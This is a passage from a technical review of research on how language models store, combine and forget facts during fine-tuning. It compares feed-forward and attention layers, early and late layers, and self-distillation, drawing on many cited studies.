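| Step-by-step reasoning | 13.2% | 28.8% | 39.0% |
| Self-patching at the best layers | 44.0% | 54.2% | 50.4% |

The unrelated states account for up to a fifth of the improvement, so most of it depends on the right content. The self-patching scores are still an upper bound, because the researchers picked the best layers after seeing the results. Step-by-step reasoning doesn't require choosing layers, and it produced about 70% of that improvement in the largest model. Once the model has written "IGFBP3", it needs to recall only one fact to find the drug.

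The position of the patch also mattered. In a separate comparison, patching the starting entity gave a mean score of 0.64, compared with 0.40 for the end of the prompt and 0.14 for a random position. The most effective patches copied states from early or late layers into middle ones. Lu Dai and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning stores new facts in early and late layers, while the circuits for reasoning are in the middle layers.

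The patches support the claim about routing better than the claim about storage. As with causal tracing, copying a state from layer 20 does not show that layer 20 stores the fact. Copying it back to layer 10 also sends the information through layers 11 to 20 a second time. Suppose the model finds IGFBP3 at layer 18, but the weights that link IGFBP3 to Mecasermin are in layer 14. The first pass finds the gene too late to use that link, but the second pass can use it. So the patch could help even if both facts are stored in the middle layers.

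This would fit the recall pathway in Gemma and Llama. If the model retrieves a fact only at the last token, in the last quarter of its layers, it can use the fact for its prediction but has few layers left for another step. Nobody has tested this connection directly. Grafting fine-tuned weights at chosen tokens of a chaining question would show whether facts that depend on recall are harder to combine than facts the model adds at the entity.

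### Training the middle layers to match

Lu Dai and colleagues also tried to close the gap during fine-tuning. They added a loss that pulls the entity's state halfway through the model, h_mid, towards its state three quarters of the way through, h_late:

L = L_answer + λ · average of ‖h_mid − h_late‖² / ‖h_late‖².

The average is over the entity's tokens. The program treats h_late as a constant, so the added term changes only the layers up to the middle. Training still used only single facts, and the finished model needed no patching.

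With λ = 1, chaining accuracy rose by 95% in relative terms in two Qwen models and by about 20% in two Llama models, while recall of the single facts stayed intact. In Qwen2.5-3B, applying the loss to tokens before the entity, or between two late layers, helped little or not at all. The choice of position and layers therefore mattered, unlike in many of the comparisons between located and random components. But if the Qwen models started near the 8% to 11% accuracy found in the earlier test, doubling it would still leave about four in five chaining questions wrong.

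## Feed-forward layers compared with attention in learning new facts

Ordinary fine-tuning changes every kind of weight at once, so it cannot show which kind learns new facts best. Two studies trained feed-forward layers and attention projections separately, with the rest of the model frozen. Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Stability Does Not Mirror Plasticity*, measured how much each part could learn and how much old knowledge the model lost. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, made a similar comparison on real facts and then investigated why old knowledge was lost. In both studies, the feed-forward layers learned new facts much better than attention did.

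### Measuring memory in bits

To measure storage without any help from general knowledge, Peng and colleagues had a model memorize random sequences. Each sequence has 64 tokens, drawn with equal probability from a vocabulary of 2,048. Specifying one such token takes log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, and no token helps to predict the next. The first token serves as a prompt, so a sequence contains 63 · 11 = 693 bits to memorize. The score is the part of this cost that the model saves:

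memorized bits = max(0, 693 + Σ log₂ p(x_t)), summed over tokens 2 to 64.

A model that guesses at random scores zero, while one that gives every correct token a probability of 0.5 is still missing one bit per token, so it has memorized 630 of the 693 bits. Dividing the total memorized bits by the number of weights gives bits per parameter.

The other task tested a skill. The prompt describes a network of 32 connected points, and the model has to list the connections a search would follow from one point to another. Breadth-first search visits all the neighbours of a point before going further, while depth-first search follows one path as far as it can before turning back. The test used new networks, so the model could not rely on memorized answers.

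The researchers first trained a whole transformer with 25 million parameters on breadth-first search and on 196,000 random sequences. It got 93% of the searches right and stored 3.6 bits per parameter, or about 90 million bits in total. This was two thirds of what the sequences contain, so the model's memory was full. The researchers then trained one part of this model, either on depth-first search or on new random sequences.

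QK and VO have 4.2 million weights each, but the feed-forward layers have 15.7 million. The researchers therefore included two feed-forward controls with about 4.2 million trainable weights each. In one, they trained a random subset of the neurons, and in the other, they trained added LoRA matrices.

| Weights trained | New sequences, bits per trained weight | Depth-first search, accuracy | Old sequences kept after learning depth-first search |
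|---|---|---|---|
| QK | 1.54 | 91.2% | 54% |
| VO | 2.30 | 91.2% | 19% |
| All feed-forward | 2.80 | 90.5% | 28% |
| Random feed-forward neurons | 2.70 | about 86% | 39% |
| Feed-forward, LoRA | 2.60 | about 86% | 26% |

Feed-forward weights were the best at memorizing, and the size-matched controls show that this was not because there are more of them. Attention was better at the new skill, by less than one percentage point against all the feed-forward weights and by about five points against an equal number of them.

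How well a part learns something does not predict how much the model will forget when that part is trained. QK and VO learned the new search equally well, but training QK preserved 54% of the old sequences, while training VO preserved only 19%. Training VO also destroyed more of the stored sequences than training the feed-forward layers did, even though VO is a poorer place to store them. The results were similar when the first stage filled only half of the model's capacity, so they do not depend on an overfull memory. However, Peng and colleagues did not report how much training changed each set of weights, and a set that changed more might do more damage for that reason alone.

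After training on new sequences, no version of the model could still complete a breadth-first search. Given the correct steps so far, the model predicted the next token correctly 59.5% of the time if random feed-forward neurons had been trained, and 49.0% if all of them had been. It did so 22.8% of the time after training attention's query and key weights (QK), and almost never after training its value and output weights (VO).

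### Storage and access

Training VO does a lot of harm to memories that are mostly stored elsewhere. Peng and colleagues suspected that this happens because attention gives the model access to what the feed-forward layers store. To test this, they trained a new model only on random sequences, reset one part of it to random values, and retrained the whole model on a tenth of the sequences. They then measured its memory of the other nine tenths.

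Random sequences have nothing in common, so retraining on some of them cannot teach the model the rest. If memory of the others returns, the information must have survived in the parts that were not reset, and retraining only restored the means of reading it. The table shows the highest share that returned for three amounts of memorized material:

| Material memorized in the first place | Feed-forward reset | QK reset | VO reset |
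|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of what QK alone could hold | 0.00% | 42.45% | 35.39% |
| 75% of what the feed-forward layers could hold | 0.02% | 2.91% | 4.89% |
| 150% of what the whole model could hold | 0.26% | about 1.8% | about 1.8% |

In the first row, QK or VO could have held all the sequences, but none could be recovered after the feed-forward layers were reset. Peng and colleagues concluded that the model stores information preferentially in the feed-forward layers and uses QK and VO mainly to access it. When there is more material than the feed-forward layers can hold, attention seems to store a little of it, since some then survives a feed-forward reset.

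The evidence for access comes mostly from the first row, where the model was using only about an eighth of its capacity. With more material, the model recovered little after any reset. The comparison is uneven because a feed-forward reset erases almost four times as many weights as a QK or VO reset. The researchers describe a size-matched reset for the search skill but none for memory. The zeros in the first column could also occur if attention and feed-forward weights held the memory jointly and it could not be read without both.

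A second test does not involve resetting anything. The researchers repeated the training on depth-first search but mixed in 1% of the old sequences:

| Old sequences kept | QK trained | VO trained | Feed-forward trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No old sequences in training | 54% | 19% | 28% |
| 1% of old sequences in training | 80% | 76% | 56% |

Relearning that 1% cannot explain gains of 26 to 57 percentage points. The model must have kept most of the other sequences in its weights, and a few reminders were enough to keep them accessible. The reminders prevented about 70% of the loss from training VO but only about 40% of the loss from training the feed-forward layers, as expected if VO updates mostly block access and feed-forward updates also overwrite what is stored. Still, 40% is a large share, so much of what looks like forgetting is a loss of access even when the trained weights are the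 ones that store the memories.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, found that a model partly recovered forgotten facts without seeing them again. They trained a small transformer on biographies of two groups of invented people. Each group's answers (home towns, employers and so on) came from a different half of a list. They then fine-tuned the model on new people whose answers all came from the second half. Recall of the first group fell to 12% before partly recovering. Even at the lowest point, the right answer ranked first among the answers in the first half for 86% of that group's facts. The model had come to favour the second half as a whole, which hid the old answers without erasing them.

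To find the weights behind this shift, Palit and colleagues restored one group of weights at a time to its pre-fine-tuning values. In the attention-only model, VO accounted for 84% of the shift. In a version that also had feed-forward layers, VO accounted for 47%, the feed-forward layers for 46% and QK for 3%. VO had about as large an effect as the feed-forward layers despite having far fewer weights, which fits the finding that training VO is especially harmful and training QK is not.

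Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, provide evidence that attention's query and key weights (QK) matter for memory too. They trained small models from scratch to memorize 262,144 random pairs, with 9 bits in each answer. The full model learned them all. When they froze QK at its random starting values, accuracy fell to 69%, a loss of about 730,000 bits. But QK has only about 66,000 weights in this model, so the loss is 11 bits per frozen weight, about three times what a weight normally holds. QK therefore cannot have held all the missing bits, and training it must help the other weights to store or retrieve them. Accuracy was lower still, at 19%, when they froze the feed-forward layers.

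Other work on language models also points to a problem with accessing facts. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts disrupted the model's attention to the important names in a question. Adding familiar facts at the end of training improved both attention and accuracy. Adding them at the end worked much better than mixing them in throughout training, even when they made up only 5% of the data.

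*Balancing Knowledge Updates* (2025) used causal tracing on Qwen2.5-7B and found that attention also contributes to factual recall, mainly in the early layers. The study proposes editing attention as a second memory alongside the feed-forward layers. However, causal tracing cannot show whether attention stores a fact or only retrieves it, because restoring a clean attention output would raise the probability of the right answer in both cases.

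### The same comparison in Qwen

Peng and colleagues repeated the comparison with Qwen2.5-0.5B, an ordinary pretrained model. To teach it new facts, they used about 15,000 trivia questions that it could not answer. To teach it skills, they used three tasks, including predicting the output of a short program. After the model learned this programming task, they retested it on the trivia questions it had originally answered correctly. The last column of the table shows how many it still got right. The numbers of weights follow from the model's dimensions.

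| Weights trained | Number of weights | New facts recalled | Program outputs predicted | Old facts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QK | 22 million | 1.0% | 29.4% | 67.2% |
| VO | 22 million | 30.0% | 29.2% | 33.0% |
| All attention | 44 million | 46.5% | – | – |
| Feed-forward | 314 million | 92.2% | 21.1% | 6.8% |
| Attention and feed-forward | 358 million | 93.7% | – | 4.6% |

The feed-forward layers again learned the most facts, and attention was again better at the skills. QK and VO together learned more facts than the sum of what each learned alone, so they seem to help each other.

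In Qwen, unlike in the small transformer, training the feed-forward layers made the model lose more old facts than training VO did. Peng and colleagues suggest that realistic tasks draw on some existing knowledge, which would act like the 1% of old sequences and protect access to old facts more than their storage. Size is a simpler explanation. The feed-forward layers have 14 times as many weights as VO in Qwen, compared with less than four times as many in the small transformer, and the Qwen experiment had no size-matched control. In the small transformer, training fewer feed-forward neurons had preserved more of the old memory.

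However, size cannot explain the feed-forward layers' advantage in learning facts. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) compared LoRA matrices of almost equal size in the same Qwen model, again with random sequences. Those attached to the feed-forward layers stored 2.27 bits per parameter, compared with 0.53 for those attached to attention.

Two other LoRA studies also found that training only the attention layers was less effective. In *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, Back, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 8-billion-parameter models on an invented phone book and the false statements in CounterFact. They found that placing LoRA in the feed-forward layers generally gave better memory than placing it in attention alone. *Rethinking LoRA Memory Through the Lens of KV Cache Compression* (2026) tested knowledge of documents and found that attention-only training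 was consistently the weakest choice, by 0.02 to 0.09 on a 0-to-1 measure of overlap with the correct answer.

Part of the feed-forward layers' advantage must come from the architecture. Tan and colleagues also attached LoRA matrices to a small frozen network with random weights. Once they let training adjust the scale of the network's output scores, the LoRA matrices on feed-forward layers stored about 3 bits per parameter and those on attention layers stored 2.3. The network held no facts beforehand, so feed-forward layers can be good at learning new facts without already storing others. The researchers point out that a feed-forward layer changes the vector at a position directly, while attention can change it only through averages over earlier positions.

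In *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (2025), one-layer models with only attention failed to learn a set of simple facts. A model with a feed-forward layer learned them perfectly, even with its attention fixed to weigh all tokens equally. If facts are easier to learn in feed-forward layers from the start of training, they will accumulate there, and those layers will be both the main store of facts and the part of the model that learns new ones most readily.

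### Training only attention on new facts

Kaplan and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-1.5B questions about four relations, such as the country a place is in. They asked each question with 20 different sets of examples in the prompt. They counted a fact as known if the model always answered correctly and as unknown if it never did. They then fine-tuned the model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts and tested it on known facts that were not in the training data.

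The model learned the question format from the known facts in the training data within an epoch or two. Accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned the unknown facts. When the researchers trained on known facts alone, accuracy stayed at about 96%, so the drop came from learning new facts rather than from fine-tuning itself.

They then trained only some of the weights. Qwen's feed-forward layers have two incoming matrices and one outgoing matrix:

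| Weights trained | New facts learned | Held-out old facts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Query only | 0.6% | 90.1% |
| Key only | 0.6% | 92.7% |
| Value only | 0.5% | 90.1% |
| Attention output only | 0.6% | 92.5% |
| All attention | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Feed-forward, outgoing | 8.6% | 91.8% |
| Feed-forward, incoming | 24.2% | 88.3% |
| All feed-forward | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| All weights | 94.6% | 78.0% |

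Attention-only training taught the model the question format but hardly any new facts. The model correctly answered 94.6% of the training questions about facts it already knew. This could be useful for developers who want a model to follow instructions without absorbing facts from the examples. On 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a dataset of instructions and responses, accuracy on held-out facts ended 7.4 points below its peak after ordinary fine-tuning, but only 0.9 points below it after attention-only training. The attention-only model was slightly worse at following instructions. A judge model rated 47.2% of its answers better than the reference answers, compared with 50.5% for the fully trained model.

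Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the amount of new factual learning determines the amount of forgetting, whichever weights are trained. The table supports this only in part. Training the query or value weights alone made the model forget more old facts than training the outgoing feed-forward matrix did, although it learned fewer new ones. More importantly, the model learned so little when only attention was trained that the experiment cannot show how much it would forget if it learned 90% of the facts that way. Among the random sequences, training QK and training VO taught the model a skill equally well, but what it forgot differed greatly.

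The two papers also seem to disagree about how much a model forgets when its feed-forward layers are trained. Peng's model kept 6.8% of its old facts, while Kaplan's answered 78%. The training data explain much of this difference. Half of Kaplan's training questions were about facts the model already knew, in the same format as the test, and they probably protected access to old facts as the 1% of old sequences did. Peng's model was trained only to predict program outputs before it was tested on the trivia questions.

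### Why the two attention results differ

Attention alone learned 46.5% of the new facts in the smaller Qwen model and 1.0% in the larger one. A shortage of weights does not explain these scores, because the attention projections have about 44 million weights in the smaller model and 154 million in the larger one. Both are far more than enough for 8,000 or 15,000 short answers.

The low scores probably reflect slow learning rather than a limit on what the weights can hold. Training only the outgoing feed-forward matrices taught the model just 8.6% of the new facts. Yet ROME rewrites the same kind of matrix, one layer at a time, with almost complete success, and Chang and colleagues stored whole sentences in the outgoing weights of 37 neurons.

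Peng's learning rate was 10⁻⁴, twice Kaplan's, and all of Peng's training questions, unlike Kaplan's, were about new facts. Kaplan chose a learning rate that worked well for training the whole model, but that rate may be too low for training attention alone. The papers do not give enough detail to compare the length of training.

Tan and colleagues found that the gap between feed-forward layers and attention depends on training length and learning rate. In a small model, LoRA matrices on attention stored 1.35 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps and 2.03 after 256,000, while those on the feed-forward layers stored 2.61 and 3.06. The feed-forward advantage thus shrank from 93% to 51%. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, raising the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.003 barely changed the feed-forward result but reduced the attention result from 0.53 bits per parameter to zero. With the smaller of two datasets,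 attention had stored 21% of the material after a run of 4,000 steps at the higher rate, and none after a run of 8,000 steps.

Kaplan's account of larger models adds to the doubt about the 1.0%. In an appendix on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, Kaplan and colleagues write that training the whole attention block did not prevent forgetting, because the block could still learn facts, and that only training a single projection worked. They cite the table above for this, but it shows the opposite for the 1.5B model. If they are right about the larger models, attention learned a substantial number of facts there, as it did in Peng's study.

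Feed-forward layers learned new facts better than attention in all of these comparisons, so that ranking is well supported. The size of the gap depends on the learning rate and the length of training, so no single figure for attention establishes its capacity.

### Forgetting follows similar names

Kaplan and colleagues next asked why new facts displace old ones. The model might run out of room, it might learn to answer every question even when it has not stored the answer, or the new facts might interfere with old facts about similar things.

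To separate these explanations, they taught the model invented places in real countries. Some names combined pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others were random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The questions, countries and number of facts were the same, and the model learned all the new facts in both cases. Learning a million facts about the name-like places lowered accuracy on real places by 39 percentage points. With the random identifiers, that accuracy never fell by more than 4 points, whether the model learned a thousand facts or a million.

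They also made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two pieces of a name-like place with pieces of identifiers. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how similar the model's vectors for each kind were to its vectors for real cities. Then they trained on 10,000 facts of each kind:

| Kind of name | Similarity to real cities (cosine) | Fall in accuracy on old facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
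| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The choice of answers mattered much less. When invented names or random labels replaced the real countries, the loss was still 38 to 41 points for a million name-like places and 4 points for identifiers.

A simple memory model explains why similarity should matter. As in ROME, a matrix maps a key, the vector for a subject, to an answer. A small training step on a new fact changes the score of any answer y for an old subject by

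change = η · ⟨u_y, u_new − ū⟩ · ⟨k_new, k_old⟩.

Here η is the learning rate, u_y is the output vector for answer y, u_new is the output vector for the new fact's answer, and ū is the average output vector under the model's current prediction. The first product in angle brackets determines which answers' scores go up or down. The second is the overlap between the two subjects' keys, which determines how much of the change reaches the old fact. Suppose learning that Bergadena is in Greece raises Greece's score by 2 relative to Italy's for Bergadena. If Bergadena's overlap with Milan is 0.71, Greece also gains 1.42 on Italy for Milan. If Italy had been ahead by 1, the model now puts Milan in Greece. With an overlap of 0.45, Greece gains only 0.90, so the model still puts Milan in Italy.

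Many new facts push an old one in different directions, so their effects partly cancel. Kaplan and colleagues showed that the remaining effect should grow with the number of new facts multiplied by their average squared overlap. This correctly predicts the order of forgetting within each experiment but not across experiments. By the measured similarities, a million identifiers have about 40 times the accumulated overlap of 10,000 name-like places, yet they caused less forgetting. The researchers claim only that their theory predicts orderings, but with the raw similarities it gets this one wrong.

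One possible reason is that much of the similarity is common to all subjects in questions of this form, and a model can cancel the effect of a common part. In their own memory model, Palit and colleagues found that learning new facts first pushed all the old ones in the same direction, but this push mostly reversed once the model had learned each new fact individually. The drift that accumulated came from overlap between particular old and new subjects. Kaplan measured forgetting after the model had learned all the new facts, when any common push would have had time to reverse.

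The identifiers rule out a lack of room as the explanation for these losses, because they take up as much memory as the name-like places. But the experiment provides little evidence about models that are nearly full. Choosing one of about 200 countries takes under 8 bits, so a million such facts need less than 8 million bits, but the model could hold about 3 billion bits at 2 bits per parameter. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) covers the other extreme, a model of 6 million parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. That model had so little spare capacity that it could not learn new text without losing old text, while larger models trained to the same loss forgot less.

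### Self-distillation

If interference causes the forgetting, a model might learn new facts safely as long as its other answers stay put. Kaplan and colleagues used self-distillation, which penalizes a model for moving away from its own earlier predictions. They first trained on known facts for one epoch, so that the model learned the question format, and saved a copy as the teacher. Then they continued on all the facts with the loss

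L = L_answer + λ · KL(teacher's predictions ‖ current predictions),

with λ = 1. The second term applies to the training questions themselves, including those about new facts, where the teacher favours a different answer. The two terms conflict there, but the model can satisfy much of both by putting the new answer first and leaving the other candidates in roughly their old proportions.

The model learned 93.4% of the new facts, nearly as many as with ordinary fine-tuning, and answered 90.8% of the held-out old ones, compared with 78.0%. The researchers also tried four methods that limit how far the weights can move, including LoRA and a penalty on the distance from the earlier weights, but none kept more than 83.4% while learning a similar number of facts. On Alpaca, self-distillation reduced the fall in factual accuracy from 7.4 points to 1.7 without lowering response quality.

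Controlling predictions works better, and a possible reason, based on the memory model, is that the distillation term acts on the scores of competing answers, where the interference occurs. A weight penalty treats all changes of the same size alike, whether they affect Milan or have no effect. Consistent with this explanation, applying the distillation term to only the teacher's 76 most probable tokens worked about as well as applying it to the whole vocabulary, while applying it to 76 random tokens did not help.

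Self-distillation also kept the vectors for old subjects closer to their original values than ordinary training did. In a middle layer, their average cosine distance from the original vectors was about 5% after self-distillation, the same as after learning random identifiers, and 11% after ordinary training on name-like places. These results don't show whether ordinary training had erased the old facts or made them unreadable. Kaplan and colleagues consider both possible, and a test like the one with 1% of old sequences could help to tell which happened.

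### Do the GPT-2 circuits contradict this?

In these experiments, the layers that seem to store facts also learned new ones fastest. Ge and colleagues had found the reverse in GPT-2, where circuits that gave the old facts a higher probability learned new ones less readily.

The two findings concern different divisions of a model. One compares feed-forward with attention weights, and each group contains both important and unimportant ones. The other compares weights that matter for a task with those that matter less, and each group contains both feed-forward and attention weights. Both patterns can hold in the same model. Suppose each of the four cells below contains the same number of weights, and the figures say how readily they learn a new fact:

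| | In the circuit | Outside the circuit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Feed-forward | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Total | 3 | 6 | |

Feed-forward weights learn new facts twice as readily as attention weights, and weights outside the circuit learn them twice as readily as those inside it. Layer type cannot explain the GPT-2 result, at least for the hierarchy circuit, because the weights inside and outside that circuit had a similar mix of layer types.

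The new facts also differed, since only the GPT-2 edits contradicted what the model had already learned. Back's experiments with CounterFact suggest that feed-forward layers keep their advantage over attention even with such contradictions, but the experiments did not compare important feed-forward weights with unimportant ones.

It is also unclear whether the GPT-2 circuits resisted the edits at all. The rest of the model may have been set to zero during the edits, and a single learning rate may have suited one part better than the other, as it did with attention and feed-forward layers in Qwen. Peng and colleagues kept the rest of the model running. They also trained a random quarter of the feed-forward neurons, a kind of control that the smaller circuits lacked, and these neurons stored almost as much per weight as the whole set.

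The same setup could test the GPT-2 result directly. An experimenter would choose a circuit's feed-forward weights and an equal number of feed-forward weights from outside it, then train each set on the same new facts. All other weights would stay frozen at their normal values, and each set would be trained at several learning rates. Running the experiment once with facts that contradict the model's knowledge and once with facts that do not would show whether important weights learn more slowly, and whether that depends on what they already store.

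## Early, middle and late layers compared

Facts may be easier to add at some depths of a model than at others. In *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) trained only the early, middle or late layers of Llama-3.1-8B on invented facts. Training the late layers worked best, which is surprising because ROME and similar methods usually edit early or middle layers.

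### Low-rank adapters

Ramnauth and Scassellati trained low-rank adapters, the small added matrices of LoRA. Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *L2-LoRA*, write the adapted matrix as

W = W₀ + BA,

where W₀ is the frozen original matrix, B is tall and narrow, and A is short and wide. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16.8 million weights. At rank 8, B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, so together they have only 65,536 weights, or 0.4% as many. The rank also limits what the change can do. BA is a sum of eight terms, each a column multiplied by a row, while a ROME edit consists of a single such term.

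### Teaching facts to a quarter of the layers

Ramnauth and Scassellati put rank-8 adapters in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. They used eight consecutive layers from the early, middle or late part of the model, or all 32. The three groups of eight cover 24 layers, so the remaining eight had adapters only in the 32-layer version.

They invented 25 facts, such as that Norvessa's capital is Lumo, and trained the adapters on eight examples of each. *Acquisition* is accuracy on new direct questions and paraphrases, such as "What is the capital of Norvessa?" *Transfer* is accuracy on less direct uses of the fact, such as "Which city is Norvessa governed from?" *Boundedness* measures whether the model avoids applying the fact where it does not belong. For example, it should answer "no" when asked whether Norvessa's capital is Merin. The scores for trained models are averages of three runs:

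| Layers trained | Acquisition | Transfer | Boundedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 15.3% | 99.3% |
| Early quarter | 32.4% | 20.4% | 37.6% |
| Middle quarter | 38.0% | 35.3% | 46.9% |
| Late quarter | 52.1% | 63.1% | 57.1% |
| All | 89.6% | 82.0% | 33.3% |

The early quarter's transfer score is barely above that of the untrained model, which must have answered some of these questions correctly without knowing the facts. Training all the layers gave the best acquisition and transfer scores, but training the late quarter scored 23.8 percentage points higher on boundedness.

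The late quarter's advantage in boundedness does not seem to come from having learned less. A model that has learned less has less to misapply, which is why the untrained model is almost perfectly bounded, but the early quarter learned less than the late quarter and was also less bounded. In a single preliminary run with only four examples per fact, adapters in all the layers reached 58.4% acquisition, close to the late quarter's score, but only 30.7% boundedness.

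The pattern was different for new word meanings, such as "daxel" meaning bird. The early quarter of the layers reached 97.2% acquisition, compared with 76.3% for the late quarter. It was also more bounded than the full set of layers (68.0% against 39.7%). But its transfer score was only 40.6%, compared with 55.0% for the late quarter and 84.9% for all layers.

Ramnauth and Scassellati also taught the model rules of behaviour, causal relationships and procedures with several steps. Of the three quarters they compared, the middle one had the best transfer on all of these, although the differences were small for rules of behaviour. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found something similar for mathematical word problems. In OLMo2-7B, adapters concentrated in one inner fifth of the layers scored 37.5%, compared with 28% for adapters in every layer. Zhang, Xie and Zhang trained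 one layer of Llama2-7B at a time on mathematics, and training the deeper layers produced larger gains with less harm to general abilities. The depth that works well for learning a skill therefore doesn't reliably indicate where a model will learn facts.

### Adapter size and different models

Adapters in all 32 layers have four times as many weights as adapters in eight. Ramnauth and Scassellati removed this difference in two ways, by raising the rank in each quarter to 32 or by lowering the rank across the full model to 2. Neither change had much effect on fact acquisition. At rank 32, the late quarter's acquisition was 50.1%, slightly lower than before. At rank 2, the full model still reached 87.2%. A rank of 32 allows more than one term per fact in every matrix, so a shortage of adapter weights probably didn't limit the late quarter's acquisition.

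The second control also repeated the original rank-8 training in each quarter. The scores for facts changed by about five points at most. For new words, the early quarter's transfer rose from 40.6% to 64.2%, and its boundedness fell from 68.0% to 46.4%, below the 51.1% of the rank-2 adapters across all layers. The early quarter kept its advantage in acquiring new words but lost its advantage in boundedness over full training.

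For facts, late layers beat early ones on transfer in all five models tested:

| Model | Late quarter's advantage in transfer |
|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 63.3 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.7 points |
| Mistral-7B | 39.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 37.8 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.8 points |

Acquisition of new words was better in early layers for four of the models, but in Qwen late layers led by 47.7 points. Ramnauth and Scassellati chose the amount of training based on Llama and used it for every model, so some of the others may have had too little.

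They also recorded how each quarter's three scores differed from those of full training, for every model, kind of learning and run. The kind of learning explained 25.0% of the variation in these differences, and the model explained 34.2%. The remaining 40.8% came from variation between runs and from combinations of model and kind of learning. A depth that works well for facts in one model may therefore work less well in another.

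The best layer for direct edits also depends on the model. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* reports that this layer varied little between datasets but lay in different parts of GPT-2 XL, LLaMA2-7B and Gemma3-12B. Within one model, editing the same layer often worked for nearly every fact. On CounterFact, editing the best fixed layer in GPT-2 XL succeeded 98.7% of the time, compared with 100% when the researchers tried every layer and picked the best one for each fact. Park and Jo also found that the usual choices of layer did not transfer reliably among their four models.

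### Why edits in earlier layers succeed

Hase and colleagues had already shown that ROME works at almost every depth, so the success of edits in early and middle layers does not mean that late layers are unsuitable. The poor score of the early adapters is harder to explain. In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a closely related model, LLaMA-3-8B, on 1,000 facts. They tried 160 places in the model, five in each layer, training one at a time. In nearly every case, the model learned almost all the facts. Accuracy on rewordings was highest when they trained around layers 3 to 8, fell in the middle of the model, and had a smaller peak around layers 20 to 25. Training later layers better preserved the model's general abilities.

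How the weights were updated cannot fully explain why the early adapters did so badly. ROME calculates its change to the weights, but Yang and colleagues used gradient descent, as Ramnauth and Scassellati did. Back and colleagues also used low-rank adapters on Llama-3.1-8B, the same base model that Ramnauth and Scassellati used. On the false statements in CounterFact, adapters in the first 16 layers generally did better than those in the last 16, and sometimes better than those in all 32. Part of that advantage may come from layers 9 to 16, which are outside the first quarter, but the layers that did best in Yang's experiment were earlier still.

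ROME changes only a feed-forward matrix, while the adapters changed projection matrices throughout each layer. This difference also seems unlikely to favour late layers, because Yang and colleagues reported the same general pattern by depth whether they trained whole layers, attention alone, feed-forward layers alone or single feed-forward matrices.

Ramnauth and Scassellati probably didn't give late layers an advantage by filling up the early ones. They taught only 25 facts, while single early layers in Yang's experiment learned 1,000. In Back's experiment, late adapters reached their limit sooner than early ones as the number of facts grew. *Reversible Lifelong Model Editing via Semantic Routing-Based LoRA* (2026) also found that editing worked less well in the lowest layers of BERT, but BERT is a much smaller model of a different kind.

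### The best depth depends on the question

Direct evidence shows that the choice of test can change which layers look best. In *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) finetuned OLMo-7B on new facts and tested whether it could combine them with facts from pretraining. Some questions used the new fact as the first step of reasoning. For example, after learning that John Doe lives in Tokyo, the model had to name the language spoken in his city. Other questions used the new fact as the second step. After learning that the mayor of Tokyo is John Doe, the model had to name the mayor of the city that contains the Sensoji temple.

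Feng and colleagues repeated the training with either the first 24 layers or the last 8 frozen. The table shows how many wrong options the model ranked above the right answer, on average, so zero is a perfect score:

| Layers frozen | New fact itself | Question with new fact first | Question with new fact second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 0.00 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 6.60 |
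| All | 9.10–9.20 | 9.25 | 9.50 |

The model learned the facts perfectly by this measure whether the early or the late layers were frozen, but each choice worsened its answers to a different kind of question. To get from John Doe to Japanese, the model needs to retrieve Tokyo early enough for later layers to use it. To get from the temple to the mayor, it first retrieves Tokyo from old knowledge, so the late layers can supply the new fact when it is needed. This matches the two routes in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, where a model retrieves a new fact either at the name or at the last token.

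The transfer questions of Ramnauth and Scassellati, such as which city Norvessa is governed from, need only one new fact. Late layers can supply the answer because no further step has to follow. Questions that need a further step after the new fact might have favoured earlier layers. But the difference in tests cannot explain why the early adapters did badly on direct questions, which Feng's models could answer after training at either depth. Ranking the right answer above a list of alternatives is easier than producing it, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since Yang and colleagues required the model to generate its answers.

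### Slow learning and unfamiliar answers

The early adapters may simply have needed more training. Ramnauth and Scassellati used eight examples per fact because that was enough when every layer had an adapter. With six examples, that setup reached only 51.7% acquisition, about the same as adapters in the late quarter reached with eight. Acquisition rises so steeply in this range that a quarter of the model that learns somewhat more slowly could score much lower.

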